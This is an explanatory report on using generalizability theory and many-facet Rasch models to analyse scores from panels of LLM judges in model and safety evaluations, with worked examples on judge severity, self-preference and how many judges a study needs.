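# Generalizability theory and many-facet Rasch models for panels of LLM judges

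## Judge panels and what makes their scores differ

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores or compares the answers of language models. The model or system that wrote the answers is called the generator. Researchers use LLM judges because open-ended questions have no answer key, and human graders are slow and expensive. For example, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) tested ten generators on 300 patient records, and each answer needed four scores, including one for patient safety. This required more than 10,000 evaluations, too many for the human experts, so a "jury" of three language models scored every answer and the experts supplied 300 scores for comparison.

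In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the practice of using LLMs as judges its usual name. They suspected that some judges favour their own answers, but had too little data to decide. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed a panel of judges from different model families as a remedy. A family is one developer's related models, such as Anthropic's Claude models. Safety evaluations now use panels too. In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) had three judges grade the replies of 25 generators in 718 conversations with simulated users in a suicide or self-harm crisis.

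The scores from such a study fit into a cross-model evaluation matrix, a table with one row for each generator and one column for each judge. The DistressBench matrix has 25 rows and 3 columns. All three judges were also generators, and eleven of the 25 generators came from a developer with a judge on the panel. The average of a row reflects more than the generator's quality, because each cell also depends on how strict the judge is, which prompts the study happened to use, and any preference the judge has for models from its own developer.

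### An invented matrix

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each have a generator model that answers users and a judge model. Both generators respond to the same two prompts, or items. In item 1, a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. In item 2, a distressed user hints at self-harm without naming it. The judges score the safety of each answer from 0 to 10.

Suppose also that we know the score each answer deserves, which we never do in practice. Alder's answer to item 1 deserves a 6 and Birch's a 7. Item 2 is harder, so each generator's answer to it deserves 2 points less than its answer to item 1. The Alder judge is lenient and adds 1 point to every answer, plus 2 more if the answer comes from its own family. The Birch judge gives every answer exactly the score it deserves.

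| Generator and item | Alder judge | Birch judge |
|---|---|---|
| Alder, item 1 | 6 + 1 + 2 = 9 | 6 |
| Alder, item 2 | 4 + 1 + 2 = 7 | 4 |
| Birch, item 1 | 7 + 1 = 8 | 7 |
| Birch, item 2 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 5 |

Averaged over the two items, the Alder judge gives Alder 8 and Birch 7, while the Birch judge gives Alder 5 and Birch 6. The panel's average is 6.5 for both generators, even though Birch is better by a full point.

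Only the family bonus changed the gap between the two generators. The lenient judge raised both scores by 1 point, and the hard item lowered both by 2 points. These shifts would matter if a model had to reach a fixed score. For example, if a company released any model that scored at least 7, Birch would pass with the Alder judge and fail with the Birch judge.

Statisticians describe these influences as main effects and interactions. A judge's main effect is its average score minus the average of all scores. The Alder judge averages 7.5 and the overall average is 6.5, so its main effect is +1, while the Birch judge's is −1. A judge with a negative main effect is severe, and one with a positive main effect is lenient. Generators and items have main effects too. An interaction is the difference between the actual score in a cell and the score that the main effects alone would give. Both generators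 average 6.5, so main effects alone would give both a 7.5 from the Alder judge. The actual scores are 8 for the Alder generator and 7 for the Birch generator, so the judge-by-generator interactions are +0.5 and −0.5.

These estimates do not match the recipe. The recipe made the Alder judge 1 point more lenient than the Birch judge, but their averages differ by 2 because the Alder judge's average includes half of its family bonus. The Birch judge has no bias in the recipe, yet it also shows an interaction of +0.5 for its own family. Other recipes would produce the same eight scores. The two generators could be equally good, with each judge adding 1 point for its own family, or the Alder generator could be better by 1 point, with only the Birch judge favouring its own family. No analysis of this table alone can choose among the three recipes. Choosing requires outside evidence, such as scores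 from people or from a judge of a third family, and the assumption that those scores favour neither family.

### Scores, comparisons and verdicts

The example used pointwise scoring, in which a judge sees one answer and gives it a number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample prompt for rating an answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same item and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues expected pointwise scores to miss subtle differences and to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of generators, so 25 generators make 300 pairs for every item.

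Severity nearly disappears in a pairwise design, because one answer gains only what the other loses, so a judge cannot be lenient to both. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families compare answers from the same four families, and their scoring gives every judge an average of 0.5 by construction. A judge can still favor answers from its own family. Pairwise designs also add a new source of error, the order in which the judge reads the two answers. Awuni and colleagues therefore showed every pair in both orders, which took 9,312 judgments on 194 prompts.

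Many safety evaluations ask judges for a binary verdict, such as safe or unsafe, or criterion met or not met. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compares four models by the share of their answers that count as unsafe. For DistressBench, clinicians wrote 6,901 criteria. A majority of the three judges decides whether a reply meets each criterion, and the score of the model that wrote the reply is the weighted share of criteria met. Verga and colleagues combined right-or-wrong verdicts by vote but averaged scores on a five-point scale.

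With binary verdicts, a judge's severity is the threshold at which it marks an answer as violating. A strict and a lenient judge will agree about a generator whose answers are all plainly harmless, but disagree about one whose answers lie close to their thresholds. When scores are percentages, this looks like an interaction between judge and generator, even though neither judge favours any generator. This is one reason to analyse such data on another scale, as the many-facet Rasch model does. Strictness is sometimes desirable. *AILuminate* (2025) uses a group of evaluator models designed to minimise the false-safe rate, the rate at which violating answers pass as harmless, because unsafe answers are rare in well-trained models and missing one is a serious error.

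### Objects, facets and designs

The object of measurement is whatever the scores are meant to tell apart. A facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different: the items, the judges, the wording of the judge's instructions, the run. A run is one repetition of the same judgment under the same conditions, and it can differ from the last because language models choose their words partly at random. (Rein and colleagues repeated the whole evaluation three times with fresh answers, so their repetitions mix the generator's randomness with the judge's.)

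The object of measurement depends on the purpose. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) applies the vocabulary to language models that grade language learners' writing, and takes the single response as the object. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) takes the system, meaning the generator, as the object, and points out that earlier applications to LLM evaluation had taken the item. A panel may tell good answers from bad ones very consistently and still rank generators poorly if most of the difference between answers comes from the items. To support a claim that one model is safer than another, a study has to take the generator as the object.

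In a crossed design, every condition of one facet meets every condition of the others, so all judges score all generators on all items. DistressBench crosses 25 generators, 718 conversations and three judges, with three repetitions, for a total of 161,550 judge records. In a nested design, some conditions occur only inside others. If each company let its own judge grade only its own generator, judges would be nested in generators, and the invented example would give Alder 8 and Birch 6. That 2-point gap would mix quality, leniency and family bonus, with no way to separate them. Nesting items in generators causes the same problem. If Alder gets only the easy item and Birch only the hard one, even the unbiased Birch judge puts Alder ahead, 6 to 5. Runs are nearly always nested in judges, since the third run of one judge does not correspond to the third run of another.

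A facet is random if its conditions stand in for a larger set, and fixed if they are the whole set of interest. A company that will use the same three judges for all its decisions may treat them as fixed. The quirks of those three judges then count as part of what the score means instead of as error, so reliability goes up. In Kishore's simulated data, it rises from 0.93 to 0.98 on a scale that ends at 1. The higher figure comes from the same data but supports a narrower claim, about what these three models would say rather than what capable judges in general would say. At least one facet has to stay random. Brennan (2003) observes in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* that if all facets are fixed, nothing remains to generalize to and the error is zero by definition.

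Treating judges as a random sample is also an idealization. Brennan concedes that literal random sampling almost never happens in testing, and it certainly does not happen with LLM judges, which researchers pick from the models they can access. So a study needs to name its judge universe, the set of judges to which its results are meant to generalize. Anand used nine judges, including one deliberately weak model and one legacy model, but took the six current ones as the main universe because a practitioner would use only those. The conclusions about how many judges a benchmark needs depended on that choice.

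### Reliability and validity

Reliability concerns whether a result would recur with other judges, items or runs from the same universe, while validity concerns whether the scores reflect safety and not something else. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, gives the example of a thermometer that is perfectly reliable but wrong because it always reads two degrees too high.

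Judges can all make the same error. If Birch earned its extra point only because its answers are longer and both judges favor long answers, every new judge with the same bias would also rate Birch as safer. An analyst could correctly remove leniency, item difficulty and family bonus and still report a difference in safety that does not exist. Kishore built a preference for length into simulated scores, and the bias did not show up in the reliability coefficients.

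Evidence of validity has to come from elsewhere, usually from a human anchor set, which is a set of answers with human scores. Researchers calibrate or check the judges against these scores. For DistressBench, three licensed clinicians labelled the replies in 75 of the conversations. Anchor sets also have limits, because human experts disagree with one another and may share a bias.

The boundary between the two ideas is less firm than the thermometer example suggests. Brennan notes that several investigators thought generalizability theory blurred it, and the choice of judge universe shows one way it does. If the universe contains only language models, a preference they all share is part of the score the study is trying to estimate. If it also includes human experts, the same preference appears as disagreement between judges, and the analysis can count it as error.

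### Two methods from educational testing

Generalizability theory and many-facet Rasch models both come from settings in which people grade people. Older test theory divided a score into a true part and a single error term. Generalizability theory splits that error by source, using tools from the analysis of variance. Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam gave the theory its defining treatment in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* in 1972, and Brennan wrote an extended account in 2001. One of Brennan's examples is a science assessment in California, where students rotated through five practical tasks and three raters marked each task. A generalizability analysis estimates how much of the variation in marks comes from students, tasks, raters and their combinations, and then predicts how precise the marks would be with more tasks or raters.

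The other line begins with the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who in 1960 published a model in which a person's chance of success on a task depends on the person's ability minus the task's difficulty. In 1989 John Michael Linacre extended it to the many-facet Rasch model, which also gives each rater a severity. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* (2009), the documentation of Linacre's software, describes the raters in this model as independent experts, not "scoring machines". The model's heaviest users at the time were in medicine, where passing or failing matters to the individual candidate, so scores need to be corrected for an examiner's harshness. Administrators of mass essay grading mostly wanted to know that the random differences between raters were small, and according to Winsteps, generalizability theory was enough for that.

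Kishore recommends a similar approach for LLM judges, using generalizability theory to plan the study and the Rasch model to find individual judges that score differently from the rest and adjust their scores. A safety comparison shares features with both settings. The marking is cheap and done in bulk, like essay grading, but there are few candidates and a release decision may depend on the result for each one.

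The move from rating people to rating AI systems has come in stages. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply the many-facet model to 15 human raters of machine-written summaries. They warn that two models of equal quality can get different ratings just because one had a harsher rater. With LLM judges, the raters are machines too, and a judge may be the same model it is scoring or a closely related one, a problem that seldom arose when examiners graded students.

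To show with a panel that one generator is safer than another, a researcher has to answer three questions. The first is whether the influences on a score can be separated at all, since three different combinations of them produced the Alder and Birch table. The second is how large these influences are in real panels, since a half-point bonus can't account for a three-point gap. The third is which arrangements of judges, items and runs can support the claim that the remaining gap is a difference in safety.

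## Splitting scores into variance components

Generalizability theory treats the generators, items and judges in a study as samples from larger sets and estimates how much each influence typically varies. For example, it estimates how much judges differ in strictness, not whether the Alder judge in particular is too lenient. We can use these estimates to work out how precisely a study can compare two generators, but not to correct any one judge's scores or to identify which of the three recipes produced the Alder and Birch scores.

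The estimation step is called a G-study (generalizability study). A D-study (decision study) then uses the estimates to predict the precision of other designs.

### The model

Suppose every generator answers every item, every judge scores every answer, and every judge repeats each judgment in several runs. Anand writes each score in such a study as an overall average, μ, plus eight deviations from it. With g for generator, i for item and j for judge, the model is:

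score = μ + g + i + j + gi + gj + ij + gij + e

Letters written together stand for an interaction, not a product.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| g | Quality of the generator | Birch's answers are safer than Alder's overall |
| i | Difficulty of the item | All generators do worse when a user only hints at self-harm |
| j | Severity of the judge | The Alder judge gives everyone higher scores |
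| gi | A generator's strengths and weaknesses on particular items | Alder does unusually well on cleaning products |
| gj | A judge's extra credit for a generator, or dislike of it | The Alder judge adds points for the Alder generator |
| ij | A judge's strictness on particular items | The Birch judge is strict about self-harm and lax about chemicals |
| gij | A judge's reaction to one generator's answer to one item | One judge objects to a phrase in Birch's second answer that the others accept |
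| e | Differences between runs | The same judge gives the same answer a 7 and then a 6 |

A generator's universe score is μ + g, the average it would get over every item, judge and run in the universe. It reflects quality as those judges score it, including any bias they share.

Each kind of deviation averages zero, and the model treats the different kinds as uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

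variance of a single score = σ²(g) + σ²(i) + σ²(j) + σ²(gi) + σ²(gj) + σ²(ij) + σ²(gij) + σ²(e)

The eight terms on the right are the variance components. For instance, σ²(j) is the variance of severity across all judges in the universe. Only σ²(g) reflects what a safety comparison is meant to measure. The other seven can be error, depending on the comparison.

The model has no term for the generator's own randomness. If a generator answers each item only once, a lucky or unlucky answer shifts all the judges' scores together, so the analysis counts that shift as part of gi. Separating this randomness from gi requires several answers from each generator to each item.

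### A matrix worked by hand

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B) answer the 80 two-turn questions of the MT-Bench benchmark. Each model then judged all the answers, including its own, on a scale from 1 to 10. Each cell below is one judge's average score for one generator.

| Generator | Qwen judge | Llama judge | GPT judge | Gemini judge | Claude judge | Average |
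|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 | 8.75 |
| GPT | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 | 8.72 |
| Claude | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 | 8.61 |
| Llama | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 | 7.86 |
| Qwen | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 | 7.13 |
| Average | 7.96 | 8.79 | 7.55 | 8.99 | 7.79 | 8.22 |

Zhu and colleagues analysed each generator's scores separately and did not split this matrix into components. The rest of this section does so by applying the standard formulas to the printed cells. The results illustrate the method more than they measure these models.

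The five generator averages have a variance of 0.500, which overstates how much the generators differ in quality. Even equally good generators would have different averages, because each judge scores some generators higher than others and these differences do not cancel out over only five judges. The calculation must subtract an estimate of this extra variance.

Analysis of variance estimates the components from mean squares. The mean square for generators is the variance of their averages times the number of judges, 5 × 0.500, or 2.501 using the unrounded variance. The mean square for judges is the variance of their averages times the number of generators, or 2.022. The mean square for the interaction uses the remainder in each cell after subtracting the score that the main effects alone would give. For example, the Qwen generator averages 7.13 and the Qwen judge is 0.26 below the overall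 average, so the main effects alone would give 6.87. The actual score is 8.02, so the remainder is 1.15, the largest in the table. The squares of all 25 remainders sum to 5.209. Only 4 × 4 = 16 remainders can vary freely, because the remainders in each row and column must sum to zero, so the mean square is 5.209 / 16 = 0.326.

Stanford AIMS Lab gives the values that such mean squares have on average. For this table, they are:

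- generators: σ²(gj) + 5σ²(g)
- judges: σ²(gj) + 5σ²(j)
- interaction: σ²(gj)

Setting the observed mean squares equal to these expressions and solving gives the components:

- generator: (2.501 − 0.326) / 5 = 0.435
- judge: (2.022 − 0.326) / 5 = 0.339
- judge-by-generator: 0.326

About 40% of the variance between cells comes from the generators. The rest comes from the judges' severity and from judge-generator interaction, where a judge scores particular generators higher or lower than its overall severity would predict. Part of this interaction may be self-preference, since each model also judged its own answers.

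Because each cell is an average over questions, the generator component includes some generator-by-item variance, and the judge-by-generator component includes some three-way interaction and noise. Zhu and colleagues' estimates for single questions suggest that each of these additions is only about 0.01.

Their own judge variances, one for each generator, range from 0.34 to 0.95. These are larger on average because with only one generator, severity and interaction look the same. If the GPT judge gives Qwen a low score, it may be strict with everyone or only with Qwen, and nothing in Qwen's scores alone can tell which. (Two of their judge variances happen to be 0.435 and 0.339 as well. This is a coincidence.)

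In a full study with items and runs, the generator mean square contains surplus from two interactions, generator-by-item and generator-by-judge. Subtracting the mean squares of both removes the three-way part twice, so it has to go back in once. With I items, J judges and R runs, the estimate is:

σ²(g) = [MS(g) − MS(gi) − MS(gj) + MS(gij)] / (I × J × R)

The method treats scores as evenly spaced numbers with no upper or lower limit. The Gemini judge gave the three best generators between 9.62 and 9.88 on a scale that ends at 10, which left almost no room to show differences among them. The analysis counts that compression as interaction, although it may have nothing to do with which generators the judge prefers.

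### Why several runs are necessary

With one run, each combination of generator, item and judge has a single score. If that score is unexpectedly low, the judge may have a stable objection to the answer (gij), or the score may be low by chance (e). A second run would show which, because a stable objection would recur. The expected mean square for the three-way term is σ²(e) + R × σ²(gij), where R is the number of runs. When R is 1, the two components can't be separated. With more runs, the variation among repeated scores gives σ²(e), and subtracting it from the three-way mean square leaves R × σ²(gij). Anand used three runs for this reason.

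For a study that will use only one run, the sum is enough, since adding items and judges shrinks both parts at the same rate. The split matters when deciding whether to pay for more runs, because extra runs reduce only σ²(e).

Each repeated run also has to produce a new response. The service Anand used to call the models stored earlier responses and returned copies for 99.8% of the repeated judgments. This made the noise appear to be zero, and Anand noticed only because of the identifiers logged for each response. Setting a judge's randomness to a minimum also makes runs agree, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias against one generator.

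### Negative estimates

An estimate of a variance can be negative, even though the variance itself cannot, because the estimate comes from subtraction. For example, the averages of the three best generators in the matrix, Gemini, GPT and Claude, lie within 0.14 points of each other, so their mean square is only 0.026. The interaction mean square for these three rows is 0.042, which makes the estimated generator variance (0.026 − 0.042) / 5, or about −0.003. The three averages differ by less than we would expect from the judges' disagreements alone.

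Researchers usually replace a negative variance estimate with zero. Zhu and colleagues did this for the variation between repeated answers from Gemini and from Claude, and note that the zeros mean the variation is negligible compared with the noise, not that there is none. Anand sets negative estimates to zero when reporting shares of variance but keeps the original values when calculating error, which avoids the bias that rounding up would introduce.

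The example also shows that generator variance depends on which generators are compared. With the same five judges and the same questions, it is 0.435 for five models of very different strength and zero for the best three. The interaction variance also falls, from 0.326 to 0.042, because more than half of it came from the row for Qwen, the weakest generator. A company choosing between two leading models learns little from a reliability figure that mostly reflects how easily judges can identify a weak one.

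### Why few generators give an imprecise estimate

The generator variance is estimated from how far the five generators' averages lie from their common mean. These deviations must sum to zero, so the estimate has only four degrees of freedom and can be wrong by a large factor. If the effects are normally distributed, an approximate 95% interval around the estimate of 0.435 runs from 0.1 to 4. The judge variance also has only four degrees of freedom.

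More items do not help, because they measure the same five generators more precisely without adding new ones. Kishore shows the same problem for judges. In simulated data with 7,200 scores but only three judge models, the estimated variance in judge severity was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Anand used 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each), and the interval for generator variance was still wider than the estimate.

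### Error in comparisons and error in grades

When two generators answer the same items and the same judges score both, several influences cancel out of the difference between their averages. A hard item lowers both averages equally, a severe judge does too, and so does a judge who is strict about one particular item. The terms i, j and ij all disappear. The terms that contain g remain, because these are the ones that can differ between the two generators. The variance they add to one generator's average is the relative error variance, written σ²(δ):

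σ²(δ) = σ²(gi)/I + σ²(gj)/J + σ²(gij)/(I × J) + σ²(e)/(I × J × R)

Each component is divided by the number of conditions over which it averages out. Adding a judge reduces every term except the generator-by-item one.

Nothing cancels when a single generator has to reach a fixed score, such as a release threshold. The absolute error variance, σ²(Δ), therefore includes the other three components as well:

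σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(i)/I + σ²(j)/J + σ²(ij)/(I × J)

The cancellation requires a crossed design.

Two coefficients, both on a scale from 0 to 1, compare these errors with the real differences between generators. The generalizability coefficient, Eρ² (pronounced "E rho squared"), is for comparisons and rankings, and the dependability coefficient, Φ (phi), is for fixed standards:

Eρ² = σ²(g) / [σ²(g) + σ²(δ)]

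Φ = σ²(g) / [σ²(g) + σ²(Δ)]

Brennan explains that Eρ² is roughly the correlation expected between scores from two studies of the same design, each with its own random sample of items and judges.

Both coefficients depend on σ²(g), the component that is hardest to estimate, and both rise if a study includes one very bad generator. The minimum detectable difference avoids this. It is the smallest gap between two generators that stands out from measurement error at the 95% level:

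minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2σ²(δ))

The 2 is there because both generators' averages contain error. In Anand's data, the interval around this quantity was only about 7% either way. The name is a slight overstatement, because a study will detect a true gap of exactly this size only about half the time. For a study to detect the gap four times out of five, the factor has to be about 2.8 instead of 1.96.

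Applied to the matrix, with item effects left out because they are so small, the formulas give these results:

| | One judge | Five judges |
|---|---|---|
| Relative error variance | 0.326 | 0.065 |
| Absolute error variance | 0.665 | 0.133 |
| Eρ² | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Φ | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Minimum detectable difference | 1.58 points | 0.71 points |

The panel's ranking looks fairly reliable, but its absolute scores look less reliable because the judges differ in severity. With four degrees of freedom for generators, the 95% intervals for Eρ² are wide, from 0.17 to 0.93 for one judge and from 0.51 to 0.98 for five.

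Five judges can't separate Gemini, GPT and Claude, whose averages are within 0.14 points of each other. The gap of 0.75 between Claude and Llama is inconclusive. It is just above the 0.71 threshold, but the interaction estimate has only 16 degrees of freedom, and allowing for that raises the threshold to about 0.77. The gap of 1.62 between Gemini and Qwen is well above either threshold.

If a different randomly drawn judge scored each of two generators, the minimum detectable difference would rise from 1.58 to 2.26 points, which is larger than the gap between any two generators' averages in the matrix. This situation arises when two companies each report a score from their own judge.

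### The single-judge ceiling

Suppose a study has one judge and keeps adding items. With J = 1, the relative error variance is:

σ²(δ) = σ²(gi)/I + σ²(gj) + σ²(gij)/I + σ²(e)/(I × R)

As the number of items grows, every term divided by I shrinks towards zero. The judge-by-generator term has no I under it, so it stays the same. Eρ² therefore approaches a limit:

single-judge ceiling = σ²(g) / [σ²(g) + σ²(gj)]

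With a single judge, the minimum detectable difference never falls below 1.96 × √(2σ²(gj)), however many items or runs are added. If a judge scores its own model family half a point too high on every answer, a thousand more answers will measure that bias more precisely but won't remove it. With J judges, σ²(gj)/J replaces σ²(gj), so each added judge lowers this minimum. Anand notes that this is ordinary D-study algebra, but that people still usually respond to a noisy evaluation by adding items.

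Each cell is already an average over 80 questions, so adding more would hardly change the one-judge Eρ² of 0.57. The score gap between Gemini and Qwen shows why one judge is so unreliable here. The gap is 0.00 points when Qwen is the judge, 0.59 with Llama, 2.11 with GPT, 2.69 with Claude and 2.72 with Gemini.

The ceiling depends on which judges the universe includes. The Qwen judge barely distinguishes the five generators, giving them averages from 7.87 to 8.02. Without it, the one-judge Eρ² rises from 0.57 to 0.77. An analyst needs a reason from outside the scores to leave a judge out, such as its being a much smaller model than the others, because dropping judges for disagreeing would make any panel look reliable.

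Judges sometimes contribute little to the error in scores. In Brennan's data from the California science assessment, the estimated interaction between students and raters was zero, so the ceiling for a single rater is 1. The students' results varied much more from task to task. Three raters marking five tasks gave a Φ of 0.70, while one rater marking ten tasks gave 0.80 with a third fewer marks. A D-study depends on such estimates, so whether to add judges or items varies by assessment.

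### A sample of judges or a fixed panel

The calculations so far treat the five judges as a sample from a larger universe, but they can also be treated as a fixed panel. Huebner, Skar and Huang, in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, explain fixed facets by imagining a repetition of the study. In the writing assessment they discuss, the rating scales are fixed, so a repetition would have new raters but the same scales. With a fixed panel of judges, a repetition would have new items but the same judges.

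If the same five judges are used every time, their likes and dislikes for particular generators recur and no longer count as error. The judge-by-generator component, divided by the number of judges, is instead added to the universe-score variance, giving 0.435 + 0.326/5 = 0.500. Severity also drops out of the absolute error, because the panel is always equally severe. The remaining error comes from the questions and from randomness in the answers and judgments. Based on Zhu and colleagues' estimates for single questions, this error is no more than about 0.013, so Eρ² rises from 0.87 to at least 0.97. The minimum detectable difference falls from 0.71 to about 0.32 points.

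Claude's lead over Llama is now clear, though Gemini, GPT and Claude are still too close to separate. This result supports only the narrower claim that these five judges would again score Claude's answers higher than Llama's on new questions of the same kind. Zhu and colleagues, who mainly study how to rotate judges, use the fixed panel's average as their reference.

A fixed panel is a reasonable choice for a company that compares versions of its own model from month to month. It is a weaker basis for telling the public that one model is safer than another, since readers will expect other competent judges to agree. Kishore notes that developers update proprietary models without notice, so the judges in a fixed panel may change within a year even if their names stay the same.

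### Generators or single answers

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) shows how far agreement about single answers can differ from a reliable ranking of generators. Thirty learners of Chinese each wrote two stories based on pictures and two replies to emails. Two trained human raters and seven language models, from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6. In this report's terms, the students are the generators, the writing tasks are the items, and the raters are the judges. Because the models are now old, the comparison matters more than the size of the estimates.

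One common measure of agreement is the correlation between two raters' scores on the same task. Song and colleagues point out that this treats the task as fixed. In effect, the object of measurement is then the single text, and the question is whether raters agree about which texts are better. For a claim about students, the task has to be random, because a student's ability should not depend on which prompt came up. The table gives the coefficients for one language model scoring one text per student:

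| Object of measurement | Stories | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| The single text (task fixed) | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| The student (task random) | 0.39 | 0.29 |

The language models' scores agreed more closely for emails than for stories, but the email scores distinguished less well between students, because students who wrote a good reply to one email often wrote a poor reply to the other. For emails, the variance between students was 0.345 and the student-by-task variance was 0.433. Both count as signal if the object of measurement is the text, since both reflect real differences in quality between texts, but the 0.433 is error if the object is the student. Even with an unlimited number of such raters, one email per student would give a coefficient of only 0.345 / (0.345 + 0.433) = 0.44. Only more tasks can raise this limit, which is the counterpart of the single-judge ceiling.

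The data also show that severity matters little for rankings. The language models differed less in overall severity than the two human raters did, but their scores were less reliable for ranking students because the models disagreed more about which students were better. With two raters and two tasks of each type, the coefficient was 0.71 for the models and 0.81 for the humans.

Adding a rater did not always help. For emails, one human and one language model gave more reliable scores than one human and two language models. The language models were the less reliable group, and they had two-thirds of the weight in a plain average of the three raters. The D-study formulas divide by the number of judges and assume that all judges come from the same universe, so they do not predict the effect of adding judges from a less reliable group.

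## Estimating severity with the many-facet Rasch model

A G-study estimates how much judges vary in strictness. The many-facet Rasch model estimates how strict each judge is and adjusts the generators' scores for it. It also puts generators on a scale with no floor or ceiling, which helps when they pass almost every safety test.

For a pass-or-fail verdict, the model is:

ln [P(pass) / P(fail)] = θ − β − α

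Here θ (theta) is the generator's quality, β (beta) is the item's difficulty and α (alpha) is the judge's severity. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of a pass, measured in logits. At 0 logits a pass and a failure are equally likely, and each extra logit multiplies the odds of a pass by about 2.7. Quality, difficulty and severity are also measured in logits, so one more logit of severity cancels one more logit of quality.

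Thomas Eckes, in the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009), gives the version for rating scales, which compares each score k with the score just below it:

ln [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ − β − α − τ(k)

The threshold τ(k) (tau) marks how hard it is to get a k instead of a k − 1. Suppose judges rate answers as harmful (0), borderline (1) or safe (2), with thresholds of −1 and +1. A generator of quality 1 answers an average item, and an average judge scores the answer, so β and α are both 0. The log-odds of a 1 over a 0 are 1 − (−1) = 2, which makes a 1 about 7.4 times as likely as a 0. The log-odds of a 2 over a 1 are 1 − 1 = 0, so those two scores are equally likely. The probabilities of a 0, 1 and 2 are therefore 6%, 47% and 47%, and the expected score is 1.40. With a judge of severity 1.5, the expected score falls to 0.79.

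### Pass rates near 100%

Suppose that two judges with severities of −0.5 and +1.5 give pass-or-fail verdicts on items of average difficulty. The model predicts these pass rates:

| | Lenient judge (−0.5) | Severe judge (+1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Generator of quality 1 | 82% | 38% |
| Generator of quality 4 | 99% | 92% |

The judges are 2 logits apart in both rows, but their pass rates differ by 44 points for the weaker generator and by less than 7 for the better one. An analysis of variance on the percentages would show judge-by-generator interactions of about 9 points, although neither judge favours either generator.

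Two judges can therefore both pass nearly everything and still differ greatly in strictness. The lenient judge fails 1.1% of the better generator's answers and the severe judge fails 7.6%, about seven times as many. If two companies published safety rates of 99% and 92%, each from its own judge, their generators could be equally safe.

Verdicts also carry little information when the pass rate is near 100%. If the lenient judge scores the better generator on 100 such items, there is a one-in-three chance that every answer passes. If they all do, maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate of the generator's quality, because a higher value always fits a perfect record better. The lenient judge would need more than six times as many items as the severe judge to measure this generator equally precisely. Harder items and more severe judges both help by lowering the pass rate.

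The logit scale can exaggerate differences at this end. A rise from 99% to 99.9% is as large in logits as a rise from 50% to 91%, and in a small study the first rise may depend on one or two failures. Users are affected by how often failures occur, so a safety claim still needs the failure rate and the judge or severity to which that rate refers.

### Estimation and the zero point

In a crossed design, a generator's total score contains everything the model uses to estimate its quality, and the same is true of each judge's and each item's total. The software starts from provisional values, calculates the total score they predict for each generator, item and judge, and adjusts the values until the predicted totals match the observed ones. According to Winsteps, this uses only the ratings that exist, so analysts don't have to fill in missing ones. Judges can score different answers, as long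 as enough shared answers link them.

Without the adjustment, a strict rater can look the same as a lenient one. In Eckes's data, eighteen human raters marked essays from a German language examination on a scale from 2 to 5. The model estimates that Rater 14 (+1.83 logits) was much stricter than Rater 10 (−1.02 logits), but their average scores were almost equal, at 3.45 and 3.48, because Rater 14 had marked much stronger candidates. Their "fair averages", the averages they would give to candidates of the same ability, are 3.15 for Rater 14 and 3.94 for Rater 10. Similarly, a generator's fair average is the score it would get from a judge of average severity.

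The ratings determine only differences between values. Adding 1 logit to every generator's quality and every judge's severity would leave all the predictions the same, so the analysis needs a constraint to fix the zero point. Eckes sets the average severity of the raters and the average difficulty of the marking criteria to zero, and leaves the candidates unconstrained. With this constraint, the two judges in the example would move from −0.5 and +1.5 to −1 and +1, and the generators from 1 and 4 to 0.5 and 3.5. The gap between the generators would still be 3 logits.

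A judge with a severity of zero is therefore average for this panel. The panel's average is zero even if all the judges are too lenient, so comparing them with human standards requires a human anchor set.

The model also predicts that when two judges disagree about an answer, the odds that the lenient one passed it depend only on the difference in severity. In the example, 51% of the weaker generator's answers pass only the lenient judge, and 7% pass only the severe judge. For the better generator, the figures are 7.5% and 1.0%. The ratio is 7.4 for both generators. Rasch analysts call this invariance, meaning that the comparison between judges does not depend on which generators they scored, and the comparison between generators does not depend on which judges scored them. If the ratio in real data changes between weak and strong generators, severity alone does not describe how the judges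 differ.

### Checking the judges

Separation reliability is the share of the variance in a set of estimates that does not come from estimation error. A value near 1 means that the analysis distinguishes generators well or, when calculated for judges, that they differ in severity and so are not interchangeable. The raters in the German examination had a value of 0.98, even after extensive training.

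Separation reliability can be high even when the differences in severity are trivial. If judges' severities have a standard deviation of only 0.1 logits, but each judge has scored enough answers to reduce the standard error to 0.02 logits, separation reliability is 0.96. LLM judges often score thousands of answers, so the size of the differences is more informative than the coefficient.

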